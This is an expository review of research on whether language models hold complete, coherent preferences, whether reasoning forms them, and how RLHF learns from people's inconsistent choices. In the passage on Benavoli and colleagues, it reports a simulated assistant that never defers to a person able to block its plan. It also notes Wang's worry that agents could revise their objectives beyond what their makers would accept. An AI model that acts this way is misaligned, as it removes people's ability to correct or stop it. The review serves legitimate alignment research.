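The average score over all 16 configurations was 59.5%. Larger models weren't always more coherent, since GPT-5.4 scored lower than the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini both with and without reasoning. Reasoning greatly improved the scores of the three GPT-5.4 models, but it helped two of the others only slightly and lowered GLM's score by almost nine points. The evidence that reasoning makes models more coherent therefore comes mostly from one family.

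When Ajayi and colleagues had the models compare two rungs of the same ladder directly, the models' choices matched the intended order 97% of the time on average.

The score is harsh, because a drop of a single answer in 20 fails the whole curve. Most of the dips were probably small, since curves that move in only one direction fitted the win rates closely. The score can also be too generous, because a model that picks the comparison statement every time, whatever the rung, produces a flat curve, which passes. Opus 4.6 had flat curves, and with reasoning on, only 58% of them showed a statistically reliable trend, the lowest share of any model. Reasoning also made such trends less common in all three GPT-5.4 models even as their scores went up, so some of their improvement may have come from more one-sided choices.

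### Incoherent or merely undecided

Suppose Nora took this test and was forced to choose each time. She picks the original hospice job over the insurer's, but the insurer's over the improved hospice job. Her curve has fallen, so she fails. But her preferences are not inconsistent, because she had no preference between the two jobs in either case.

Ajayi and colleagues reason that a model that prefers A to B should also prefer a better version of A to B. That is correct even if the model's preferences are incomplete, but picking A when told to choose doesn't show that the model prefers A. They point out that win rates were usually near 0% or 100%. This is weak evidence of preference, because they had set the models to give the most probable answer each time, so an arbitrary pick would tend to repeat itself. Reversing the order of the options rules out picks based on position, but not picks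 based on some irrelevant word.

Other tests of completeness have the same weakness. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) tells models "You must choose one option" and counts a preference as complete if the model picks the same option when the options change order. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) measures the probability that a model's answer is one of the options on offer, so a model that always picked one of them at random would get a perfect score. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) notes that forcing a choice between incomparable options can make a fully rational agent look less than rational.

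Experimenters could address this by letting models say that they have no ranking, as some have done with people. However, developers train models to decline certain questions, so a refusal might reflect that training rather than a gap in the model's preferences. In a voting experiment described below, models in the Claude family declined or gave an unusable answer in 150 of 560 trials, while models in the Llama family never did. This difference probably doesn't mean that Llama models have more complete preferences about life and death. A better test would let models decline, add small improvements to each option, and use subjects that models discuss freely, such as jobs and holidays.

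### Several rankings in one model

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, offer a different explanation of inconsistent choices. Imagine three voters who rank three options as follows:

- A, then B, then C
- B, then C, then A
- C, then A, then B

Each voter is consistent, but A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two votes to one. If a language model answered each question using one of several rankings chosen at random, its choices could form a cycle in the same way.

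Chawla and colleagues had seven open-weight models compare every pair of 50 items in each of four tasks. Two tasks were matters of judgment (which joke is funnier, and which person a runaway car should hit), and two were factual (which city is bigger, and which isotope has the longer half-life).

The first test was whether one ranking plus random noise could explain the answers. If it could, a model that usually picks A over B and B over C should pick A over C at least as reliably as it makes either of those choices. GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete. In nearly every combination of model and task, violations like this were too common for noise to explain. They persisted when the wording and order stayed fixed.

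Chawla and colleagues then fitted a mixture of up to five rankings. In their model, each answer comes from one ranking drawn at random, with some further chance of a pure guess. The mixture usually predicted held-out choices at least as well as a single ranking did, and often better. To summarize each mixture they used an effective number of rankings, which is 1 if a single ranking does all the work and 2 if two share it equally:

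| Model | Whom to sacrifice | City populations |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.9 | 3.0 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.9 | 2.2 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.4 | 4.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.9 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.0 | 1.0 |

(Figures near 5 are less secure, because the method recovered up to four rankings well in simulations but struggled with five.)

The last column shows that a model can need several rankings even for a question with a right answer, so the counts in the middle column need not reflect competing moral outlooks. DeepSeek-R1 14B put Denver, the 19th largest city in the United States, third among the 50 cities in two of its rankings and 41st in the main one, and it would be odd to attribute that difference to conflicting values. Chawla and colleagues did find something like competing outlooks in human answers to the same dilemmas, where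 the largest component spared children and pregnant women and a smaller one spared doctors and executives. But those answers came from many people, who may disagree with one another.

We might therefore see a mixture of rankings if a model had incomplete preferences, of the kind a multi-utility representation describes, and had to answer anyway. We might also see this if the model were confused about the options.

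More recent results suggest that even a mixture is often too simple a description. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.2, Llama 4 and versions of Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, all without reasoning. The models read pairs of short stories in which someone violates a moral principle, such as loyalty or fairness, and said which was worse. The researchers read the probability of each answer directly from the model instead of estimating it from repeated trials. Each model was given 12 sets of stories, at six levels of severity and in two orders.

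The more probable answers fitted a single ranking in 36 of the 60 sets, but the probabilities fitted a mixture of rankings in only 13. The second test can be harder to pass because it constrains the exact figures. Suppose a model picks x over y 90% of the time and y over z 90% of the time. In any mixture that fits, 10% of the rankings put y above x and 10% put z above y, so at least 80% must put x above z. If the model picks x over z only 55% of the time, its more probable answers fit a single ranking, but its probabilities fit no mixture. Every mixture that Chawla and colleagues' method can produce would have passed the second test. The two studies don't contradict each other, since they used different models and questions, but a mixture can outperform a single ranking and still be wrong.

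Reversing the order of the two stories changed the result in 26 of 30 cases. In one set, Grok ranked physical harm as the worst violation in one order and as the second least bad in the other. Yet when Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers over all 12 sets, four of the five models seemed to share nearly the same sensible ranking, with physical harm as the worst violation and disloyalty as the least bad. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, that average ranking did not match the ranking from any individual set. *Utility Engineering* also averaged over orders before fitting its utilities, so those utilities could look coherent even if the underlying answers were not.

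A fixed mixture of rankings also can't explain dips in the ladder experiment beyond those due to chance. If every ranking in the mixture puts a better outcome above a worse one, the better outcome must win against any rival at least as often as the worse one does. Such dips require the mixture to change with the wording.

### The same choice in other words

In *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, Wang and Zhang (2026) asked 82 models from 11 families to vote for one of two options, and deliberately varied the wording. Anyone who chooses A survives, while those who choose B die unless enough others also choose B. One version began with what would happen to the individual voter, and the other described what would happen to each group. The models chose B in 4.3% of trials with the first wording and 68.8% with the second.

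This effect is huge, but it may not be a change of preference. Whether B is a good choice depends on how many others will choose it, and the wording could reasonably affect a voter's guess about that. The first version also states that anyone who picks A will survive, which readers of the second have to work out. A fairer test of procedure invariance would not depend on guesses about other people.

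In an earlier study, *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) tested GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash and found that small changes to a scenario often led the models away from principles they had endorsed in general terms. But some of the paired prompts ask different questions. In one pair, the first prompt asks whether people care more about looks than money when choosing a partner, and the second tells the model to choose a partner as "Peter". Someone could believe that most people care more about looks and still choose the richer partner.

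Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, found more stability by studying models' behavior. They used 15 standard tasks to measure how much models cared about their own payoff, other players' payoffs, inequality and the environment. The models then played three games in which individual and shared interests conflict. The researchers estimated preferences together with habits that could distort play, such as short-sightedness and repeating the last move. Preferences measured by the standard tasks didn't consistently predict how models played, but estimates from one game helped predict play in the others.

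So the models were somewhat consistent across similar situations. But that consistency may come from the character each model was playing, whose priorities the prompt had described, rather than from the model itself.

### Whether reasoning forms the preference

Ajayi and colleagues think reasoning lets a model access structure that is already there. They argue that if reasoning built preferences, it should help most where a model is least coherent. In GPT-5.4, reasoning raised the score from 56% to 90% on outcomes about life and species, but only from 7% to 10% on religion.

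This is weak evidence. The religion category contained only one ladder, and the category on life and species only four. Across model sizes the pattern is reversed, since GPT-5.4 Nano, the least coherent of the three, gained the most. The premise is also doubtful. Sen's assertive gaps remain after any amount of reflection, so someone who constructs preferences by reasoning may make the least progress on the questions where she is most torn.

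A language model's internal activity can show which answer it will give before it writes anything. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, examined the activity of Qwen3-4B, a small model run without reasoning, as it chose between smaller rewards soon and larger ones later. By the end of the prompt, the activity had separated into two clear groups, one for each kind of choice. But when only a six-month investment could meet a given deadline, the model still picked a ten-year investment about half the time, largely depending on which option came first. Detecting an upcoming answer inside a model therefore doesn't establish that the model has a lasting preference.

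When models do reason, their answers change in a consistent direction. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) scored models on ten basic values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory. Reasoning step by step raised the scores for hedonism and achievement most and slightly lowered the score for power. It also made answers about 10–14% less sensitive to economic circumstances, social norms and hierarchy in the prompt, but 13% more sensitive to risk. They illustrate the shift with models ranging from the old GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 to DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-8B, so newer models may behave differently. The consistency of the shift makes it unlikely that reasoning merely adds noise, but it could still mean that models read the questions more accurately, or that written reasoning pulls them towards certain kinds of answer whatever the question.

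Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026), in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, asked whether reasoning brings a model's conduct into line with the values it states. For each of several thousand personal dilemmas, a model rated which of Schwartz's values its advice should encourage. It then advised the user, either directly or after four written steps of reasoning. The researchers scored how well the advice matched the ratings on a scale from 0 to 1, where random labels would get about 0.3:

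| Model | Direct advice | Advice after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.48 | 0.50 |

Reasoning made the match worse in three of the four models. Values such as achievement and stimulation often came up in GPT-4o's reasoning but not in its advice. Rakshit and colleagues call this pseudo-deliberation, meaning reasoning that seems principled but isn't reflected in what the model does.

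Real deliberation could look much the same, though. If Nora thinks carefully about pay and then decides that meaning matters more, pay will appear in her reasoning but not in her decision. The models also rated the values before they reasoned about the dilemma, so advice that departs from those ratings might reflect a change of view. Asking for the ratings again after the reasoning would help show whether their views had changed.

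### An experiment that could decide

None of these studies separates forming a preference from reading the options better. An experiment could do so in four steps, and Nora's jobs would serve as material:

1. Find pairs that the model doesn't rank. Let it decline to choose, check that it can rank the jobs on pay alone and on meaning alone, and improve one job slightly to rule out indifference.
2. Have the model reason about each pair many times, starting afresh each time.
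3. After each run, keep the reasoning in the conversation and ask about new pairs that involve the same trade-off, such as teaching and advertising. Ask for some of the answers as salaries or ratings.
4. Repeat the third step with only the verdict in the conversation, and then with reasoning from another run that reached the same verdict for different reasons.

If reasoning only helps the model read off a preference it already has, most runs should end in the same choice, and a clear summary of the two jobs should work about as well as reasoning. If reasoning forms the preference, the model should choose the hospice in some runs and the insurer in others, and its later choices should follow the reasons given in each run. For example, it should later choose teaching if it picked the hospice because meaning outweighs pay, but not necessarily if it picked the hospice for the short commute.

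The fourth step matters because models tend to stay consistent with whatever is already in the conversation, which is why Gu and colleagues started a new session for every prompt. If the verdict alone produces the same later choices as the full reasoning, the model is only sticking to its answer. Researchers could also look for an internal signal like the one in Qwen3-4B before the reasoning starts. If that signal predicts how each run will end, the reasoning probably didn't create the preference.

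The newest models in the ladder experiment are GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and developers have since released stronger ones. The experiment would be worth repeating on them, since a model that reasons better might be better able to form a preference and keep to it.

### Identifying hard choices and resolving them

The philosopher Kangyu Wang thinks that current AI agents, unlike people, can't identify hard choices, meaning choices between incomparable options. Even if they could, he thinks they couldn't resolve one as people do, by deliberating until they preferred one option. He calls these the Identification Problem and the Resolution Problem.

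His argument about identification concerns agents built to optimize several objectives at once. A self-driving car, for example, may score each possible path for safety, comfort and progress, multiply each score by a weight engineers chose, and add the results. Every path gets one number, so no two paths can be incomparable.

Engineers can avoid choosing weights by keeping every option that is Pareto optimal, which means that no alternative improves on it in one respect without being worse in another. Wang describes a simulation of hundreds of rules for allocating donated livers, in which researchers discarded the inferior rules and left policymakers to choose among the rest. But this method keeps far too many options. In a choice between preventing the Holocaust and eating a piece of cake, it keeps both, because eating the cake is better in one respect. The method also can't distinguish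 incomparable options from equally good ones. Measuring how evenly an agent's probabilities are spread doesn't help either, since a 50–50 split could come from uncertainty, a tie or incomparability.

Wang is right about agents that use a single score, but his proposed solution shows that the problem doesn't extend to optimizers in general. He suggests giving an agent several reward models, which are scoring systems with slightly different weights, and having it prefer an option only when they all agree. This is a multi-utility representation in software. With Nora's range of weights, it would leave her two jobs unranked, even though each of its parts is an ordinary optimizer.

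The designers would still have to decide which weights to include. If the range is too narrow, the agent will miss hard choices, and if the range is too wide, the agent will treat easy choices as hard. The reward models might also disagree only because the designers don't know the correct weights. Wang insists that this case is different because a correct answer exists. But the agent's output would be the same in both cases, so the difference lies in what the designers take the reward models to represent.

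Wang thinks that when language models say a choice is hard, they are predicting what a decision-maker would say, without weighing objectives of their own. For example, a model that recommends Lisbon over Barcelona doesn't want to eat the seafood there. He adds that no study has shown a language model identifying incomparable options, and that behaviour alone can't clearly distinguish incomparability from a tie or uncertainty.

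That last claim seems too strong. Slightly improving one option can help rule out a tie, and full information about the options removes one kind of uncertainty, as in the experiments with people. Like the evidence about people, this evidence would fall short of proof.

*Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) tests a narrower skill by giving models an incomplete set of preferences and asking questions that the set may or may not settle. GPT-5.2 and the open-weight OSS-120B tended to give up too early and call two items incomparable when a chain of preferences connected them. Other models gave an answer when none followed. One intervention made Gemini 2.5 Pro better at spotting gaps but led Claude Sonnet 4.5 to report gaps where there were none. These are errors of logic about preferences that someone else supplied, so they don't show whether a model can recognize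 a gap in its own preferences.

For Wang, resolving a hard choice means going from no preference to a preference through deliberation that changes the agent. Tossing a coin or switching off all but one of the reward models doesn't count. People can resolve hard choices because they can moderate their desires and rethink their priorities. He argues that no known technology lets an AI agent change its objectives in a similar way. Some systems adjust their own rewards, but within a framework that people designed for human purposes.

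This shows that such systems lack independence, which isn't quite the same as being unable to resolve a choice. Nora didn't design her capacity to rethink her priorities either; it came from evolution and upbringing. Wang would answer that her capacity doesn't serve a designer's purposes. That difference is important, but a process that serves someone else's purposes could still produce a new preference. An agent with Nora's range of weights could work through the choice between teaching and advertising, lean towards teaching as she did, and so come to prefer the hospice, without any change to the program that narrowed its range.

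The reason the agent leaned towards teaching matters more. If a random number decided it, the agent still chose at random, only one step earlier. If it leaned that way because of considerations about teaching that would also guide its other choices, it is much closer to what Wang says people do. He is unsure that anyone should build such an agent, because one that can revise its objectives to settle a hard choice might also revise them in ways its makers would never have accepted.

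## Learning values from people whose preferences are unfinished

Most developers want a language model to act on people's preferences rather than form its own. The usual way to teach it those preferences is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has three stages:

1. The language model writes two answers to a prompt, and a person, known as an annotator, picks the better one. (Some developers ask annotators to rate single answers instead.)
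2. Developers use many of these choices to train a reward model, which gives any answer a score.
3. They adjust the language model so that it writes answers the reward model scores highly.

The second stage needs a rule that links scores to choices. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, the probability that an annotator picks A is

P(A ≻ B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

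If the scores are equal, each answer should win half the time. If A scores 1 higher, it should win 73% of the time, and if it scores 2 higher, 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) discusses a more general rule called Boltzmann rationality. Under this rule, the chance that a person chooses an option is proportional to e^(βU), where U is the option's expected utility and β is how reliably she picks the better option. She chooses at random if β is 0, and almost always picks the best option if β is very large. With two options and β set to 1, this is the Bradley-Terry formula. Both rules treat an annotator as someone who has a complete ranking but sometimes makes mistakes when choosing.

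*Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) lists three assumptions behind RLHF: each annotator has a preference about the answers, the task captures that preference, and combining the responses of annotators who disagree recovers the true signal. The paper questions the first two, whereas other researchers have mostly questioned the third, because people can disagree for good reasons.

An example shows why the first one matters. Suppose 75 of 100 annotators pick answer A over answer B. They might all lean slightly towards A, each with a 75% chance of picking it. Or 75 might firmly prefer A and 25 firmly prefer B. Or 50 might firmly prefer A while the other 50 have no opinion and split evenly. The formula gives A the same lead in all three cases, about 1.1 points, although in the last case everyone who has an opinion prefers A.

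### Scoring the same thing twice

A single response can't show whether the annotator had a preference. Researchers need people who judged the same thing more than once, and most RLHF datasets rarely include repeats. Ghafouri and colleagues found two they could use. In PRISM, people score a chatbot's replies, and in PluriHarms, 100 people rate how harmful various requests are. Both use scales that go up to 100. The researchers used software to find similar prompts that the same person had rated, and called a pair of ratings inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points. By this measure, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent.

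Both figures probably overstate how often people contradict themselves. In just over half of the 136 PRISM conflicts, the annotator was scoring two different replies, which might deserve different scores. The rate also depends heavily on which pairs the researchers count, and a check on a much larger pool of 43,933 PRISM pairs gave 55%. The PluriHarms ratings come from only seven pairs of prompts, and in four of these the researchers judged one prompt more harmful than the other. In about 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" cases, the annotator rated the prompt that the researchers judged more harmful over 15 points higher, as a careful person should.

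The three pairs of prompts that the researchers judged equivalent are better evidence. About one in six annotators gave equivalent prompts ratings that differed by more than 30 points. One person gave the maximum harm score of 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for ways to manipulate the boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

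The wording seems to have pushed people in one direction here, since the average harm score was 80 for the first version and 65 for the second. In another pair, about looking for weaknesses in an app, the averages were almost identical (48 and 49), yet 22% of annotators gave the two versions scores more than 30 points apart. These annotators were inconsistent, but the wording did not push scores in either direction overall. The two prompts may not have been equivalent, though, since only one specified that the researcher would not exploit the weaknesses.

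The researchers also looked at 44 cases in PRISM where someone had scored exactly the same reply to the same prompt, from the same model, at least 15 points apart. They sorted these by the most likely explanation:

| Explanation | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A friendly reply to "Hello", scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 |
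| Measurement artifact | 4 | A reply that only repeated the user's words, scored 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | A reply agreeing with the user about people who lead insurrections, scored 63 and 85 |

Ghafouri and colleagues chose these cases because the scores conflicted, so the table doesn't show how many annotators in general lack a preference. The classification also depended largely on what the conversation was about. They called a case a non-attitude when they couldn't think of a plausible preference that anyone might have about the reply, so all 18 conflicts over greetings and other small talk predictably ended up in that group. But someone might reasonably mark down a greeting after seeing a warmer one from another chatbot. The difference between the 14 constructed preferences and the one genuine preference is slight, since both groups involve contested questions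 on which a person could see merit in either score. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers might classify borderline cases differently.

### Leaving out the inconsistent annotators

Inconsistency would matter less if it averaged out. To test this, Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as privacy and self-harm. They measured each person's consistency by comparing how much their scores varied within a theme with how much they varied across randomly chosen prompts. On average, the more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13 points more harmful than the other half did. Removing the less consistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. The researchers also simulated panels of five, about the size developers often use. Drawing panels only from the more consistent half changed the verdict on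 17 prompts, and drawing them only from the less consistent half changed it on 11.

This shows that the choice of annotators matters, but not that the people removed had no preferences. Someone who scores five privacy prompts 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, because the prompts range from harmless to dangerous, counts as less consistent than someone who gives them all 95. So some of the "inconsistent" annotators may have drawn finer distinctions. Removing the same number of people at random would also change some close verdicts, and we can't judge the 18.6% without knowing how many.

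One objection is that a better noise model could handle all this by estimating how reliable each annotator is and how ambiguous each item is, then giving less weight to unreliable answers. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that such models exist but reply that the four kinds of response need different treatment. They also argue that an ordinary noise model is poorly suited to inconsistency that leans in one direction, in this case towards judging prompts less harmful.

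The objection seems right about non-attitudes. If someone answers at random, a good noise model will learn to ignore her answers, and the researchers themselves suggest weighting annotators by reliability. A model could also correct for lenient annotators, but someone would first have to decide that the strict ones were right.

The reply is stronger for constructed preferences. We can use a noise model to estimate that one wording of the reactor request makes people rate it 15 points more harmful, but not to determine which wording produces the right score. If the model averages the scores, the result depends on how often each wording appears in the data.

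Any of these corrections requires repeating some questions, which is fairly cheap. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of the items in a $5,000 annotation project would cost another $250. They leave open whether filtering or reweighting annotators would improve the trained model.

### How a forced choice turns a gap into noise

Suppose an AI careers adviser learns Nora's preferences by asking her to choose between jobs. She still accepts any weight on pay from 0.4 to 0.6, and the adviser won't let her say she can't rank two jobs. So for each choice she uses whatever weight in that range feels right at the moment, and all of them are equally likely. She chooses the original hospice job over the insurer's when the weight is below 0.5, which is half the time, and the improved hospice job over the insurer's when it is below 0.55, which is three quarters of the time. She always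 chooses the improved hospice job over the original.

The adviser then fits Bradley-Terry scores to her answers. The first two results imply that the original hospice job and the insurer's have equal scores, and that the improved hospice job scores 1.1 higher than both. But those scores make the wrong prediction about the third comparison:

| Choice | How often Nora picks the first job | What the scores predict |
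|---|---|---|
| Original hospice or insurer | 50% | 50% |
| Improved hospice or insurer | 75% | 75% |
| Improved hospice or original hospice | 100% | 75% |

Nora looks erratic when the insurer is one of the options and perfectly reliable when it isn't. But she never makes a mistake, because each choice fits a weight she finds acceptable.

In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Alessio Benavoli and two colleagues prove a general result of this kind. They consider a rational person who combines two utility functions using a weight that varies slightly from one choice to the next. To an observer, she looks like someone with a single utility function who makes random errors. These apparent errors grow with the difference between her gains on the two functions. The hospice job is 4 points worse than the insurer's on pay and 4 points better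 on meaning, a difference of 8. The improved hospice job is 0.4 points better than the original on both, a difference of 0, so she makes no apparent errors when choosing between them.

An assistant that mistakes gaps in a person's preferences for errors may also be less willing to let her decide. In Benavoli and his colleagues' model, an assistant can carry out a plan, do nothing, or defer to a person who can block the plan. If the assistant is certain what the person wants and believes she makes mistakes, deferring is never its best option. In 1,000 simulations, each with 30 noisy choices to learn from, an assistant that kept only its best estimate of the person's preferences never deferred. The researchers recommend letting people say that two options are incomparable, and having the assistant learn several utility functions while tracking its uncertainty about them.

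They also say that the current procedure for aligning AI is "flawed from the start" because it forces people to choose. That goes too far, because many RLHF comparisons are between a clearly better answer and a clearly worse one, and few people would want to say they can't choose between those.

Forced choices can also hide gaps when a person breaks ties consistently. If Nora always broke ties in favour of the attribute she cares about most, as participants tended to do in the 1975 study Slovic describes, the adviser would see a firm preference for one job and no sign that anything was missing.

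### When behaviour cannot separate errors from preferences

Anyone who tries to infer values from what people do faces a broader problem. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Mindermann and Armstrong, 2018) studies inverse reinforcement learning, which works backwards from people's behaviour to their goals. The paper treats behaviour as the product of a reward function, which represents what a person wants, and a planning algorithm, which represents how she turns her wants into actions. It proves that behaviour doesn't uniquely determine the two.

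Suppose Nora always chooses the more meaningful job. She might value meaning and choose well. She might hate meaningful work and reliably do the opposite of what she wants. Or she might want nothing in particular and be following a habit. Each explanation can predict the same choices in every situation, so we can't learn which is right by watching her for longer.

Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler explanations, doesn't rule out the strange ones. The second explanation is hardly more complicated than the first, since it only reverses both her wants and her way of pursuing them. Mindermann and Armstrong prove that a reasonable preference for simplicity isn't enough to distinguish the true explanation from others that would lead an assistant to serve the person very badly. They conclude that the learner needs "normative" assumptions, which observation alone can't supply. An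 example would be that people's careful choices usually reflect what they want.

*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a forum post about the same result, compares preferences with scientific theories. If two theories make the same predictions, no data can tell them apart, and we can use either one to make predictions. With preferences, the choice matters a great deal, because an assistant that thinks Nora loves meaningful work will help her find it, while one that thinks she hates it will try to keep her away from it.

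Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest assuming that people make sensible use of limited time and mental effort. A learner could then tell a failed plan from an intended result, and give more weight to choices that people thought about for longer. They say this may avoid the problem that Occam's razor can't solve. The approach is plausible, and it doesn't conflict with Mindermann and Armstrong's proof because it adds an assumption about which choices to trust.

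Constructed preferences make the problem worse. Mindermann and Armstrong ask how to find a person's true reward function when many candidates fit her behaviour. If Nora hasn't settled how much pay matters, there may be no true reward function to find, even with a correct assumption about her errors. An adviser that relies only on her careful choices could still infer that pay matters little to her if it asks about teaching first, or a lot if it asks about the bank first.

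Nora still prefers the improved hospice job to the original, and she would correct a salary she had misread. An adviser could learn these facts, along with the range of weights she accepts, without pretending she has chosen a weight within it.

### The case against preferences as the target

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think the problem is more fundamental than how to measure preferences. They challenge each part of the dominant approach to AI alignment, which they call "preferentist". This approach models people as roughly maximizing a utility function, treats such maximization as the standard of rationality, and aims to satisfy one person's preferences or the combined preferences of many.

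They first argue that preferences are too thin to represent values. A preference only ranks one option above another. It doesn't include the reasons, which often involve richer concepts such as honesty or beauty. We need those reasons to predict what someone would endorse in a new situation. If the adviser knows only that Nora chose the hospice, it can't tell whether she would also like teaching, but it can make a reasonable guess once it knows that she wanted to care for people face to face.

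They propose modelling decisions in three stages. A person first evaluates the options separately on each value that matters to her. Where possible, she then weighs these values against one another in a way that suits the context, which may leave some options unranked. Finally, she acts on the resulting ranking, even if it is incomplete. Nora has done the first stage and is stuck on the second. A system that learns only from her final choice has data on the third stage and must infer the first two.

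They also argue that preferences change and depend on context. If Nora's priorities shift after a year at the hospice, matching her preferences could mean serving either her earlier self or her later one. They add that preferences can be morally unacceptable, and that expected utility theory covers how to pursue preferences but not which ones to have.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept reward models for narrow tasks. People can usually trade off price against quality when they buy groceries, or time against comfort when they plan a trip. Annotators also tend to judge something narrower than overall goodness, such as how well an answer follows the user's instructions. Someone can make that judgment without having settled how much meaning matters in life. It would be a mistake to treat the resulting scores as a guide to what people want in every context.

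For more general systems, they instead propose standards that suit the system's social role, which the people it affects should negotiate and agree on. An AI assistant would aim to be a good assistant rather than to maximize one user's satisfaction. This helps in Nora's case because people could agree on what makes a good careers adviser even though nobody, including Nora, knows how much pay should count. For example, they could agree that a good adviser gives accurate information, points out considerations she has missed and doesn't push her towards an employer.

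There is also a good case for keeping preferences. Researchers or officials would still have to ask people which standards an assistant should meet, and the answers could depend on wording or be non-attitudes, just like ratings of chatbot replies. Most people have probably thought less about the duties of an AI assistant than about their own jobs.

A good assistant also has to find out what the user wants. An adviser that followed an agreed standard but ignored Nora's clear preference for the improved hospice job would be a bad one. If the standard gave her preferences no role, the adviser could easily use it as an excuse to tell her what is good for her.

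Several of the objections apply only to complete and fixed preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves describe ways to represent incomplete ones. Benavoli and his colleagues still make satisfying human preferences the assistant's goal, but they drop the assumption that those preferences are complete. This deals with Nora's gap, but not with preferences that are cruel or that the assistant has helped to form. For those, a designer needs some standard besides the preferences. The most defensible position is probably that an assistant should follow the preferences a person clearly has, within limits that other people have agreed on, and rely on the standards of its role where that person has no clear preference.

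### Language models as interpreters

Some newer systems use a language model to work out a person's preferences from what she writes. If she writes that she hates long layovers and is on a tight budget, the model estimates what each flight is worth to her. Another program uses these estimates to choose a flight.

Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, checked whether such estimates agree with one another. They gave six models short descriptions of what a person wanted in a flight, an apartment or a hotel room. They asked the models for the most the person would pay for a single item, and for how much the price of one offer would have to change before the person was indifferent between it and another.

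The two kinds of answer should match. Suppose a model estimates that the person would pay up to $400 for flight A, which costs $350, and up to $460 for flight B, which costs $380. Flight A would then leave her $50 better off and flight B $80 better off, so B's price would have to rise by $30 to make her indifferent between the flights. If the model instead estimates that B's price would have to fall by $10, this answer favours A even though the model's estimates of what she would pay favour B. The same kind of test produced preference reversals between gambles.

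Ford and colleagues asked each model 300 questions, 15 times each, and averaged the answers so that random variation would matter less. The last column shows the typical error that remained when they fitted the best possible single utility function to the hotel answers, as a share of the listed price:

| Model | Comparisons where the answers conflicted | Comparisons where the preferred offer reversed | Error for hotels |
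|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.4% | 12.5% | 19.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.1% | 8.3% | 18.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 83.3% | 2.1% | 19.2% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 64.6% | 4.2% | 23.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 87.5% | 10.4% | 36.0% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 41.7% | 2.1% | 44.9% |

The errors were much smaller for flights and apartments, between 1.6% and 6.1%. Qwen had the fewest detectable conflicts but the largest hotel errors, probably because its answers varied so much that conflicts were harder to detect.

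A reversal means the program would book a different flight depending on which question its designer had chosen. Reversals were fairly rare. Ford and colleagues didn't ask people the same questions, so we don't know whether the models are less consistent than the people they stand in for. Their test also assumes an extra dollar always matters equally, which may be false for someone on a tight budget. A model could also be perfectly consistent and still be wrong about the user's preferences.

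A model also has to detect when the user's words don't settle a question. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* tests this with bundles of items. Suppose Nora ranks four job benefits from best to worst: pension, holiday, training and gym membership. One employer offers the pension and the gym, and the other offers holiday and training. Her ranking doesn't determine which package she prefers, because the first has her favourite benefit and the second has her next two. GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OSS-120B nearly always picked the bundle with the single best item, even when that bundle had only one item and the other had 20. Their answers rarely mentioned that the choice relied on an assumption.

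Letting the models write and run code didn't help with these comparisons, because they built the same assumption into their programs. Offering "there is not enough information to decide" as an answer helped on some tasks.

Newer models seem to make the opposite mistake. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 4,320 problems in which they had to act, ask a question or propose relaxing a constraint. Sometimes a preference was missing but made no difference. For example, the same apartment might be the best choice for a group however one member ranked two of the options, so the model should choose it. GPT-6 Astra made the right decision 92.6% of the time, and 303 of its 321 errors came on problems where it already had enough information to act, as did 468 of Claude Sonnet 5's 551 errors.

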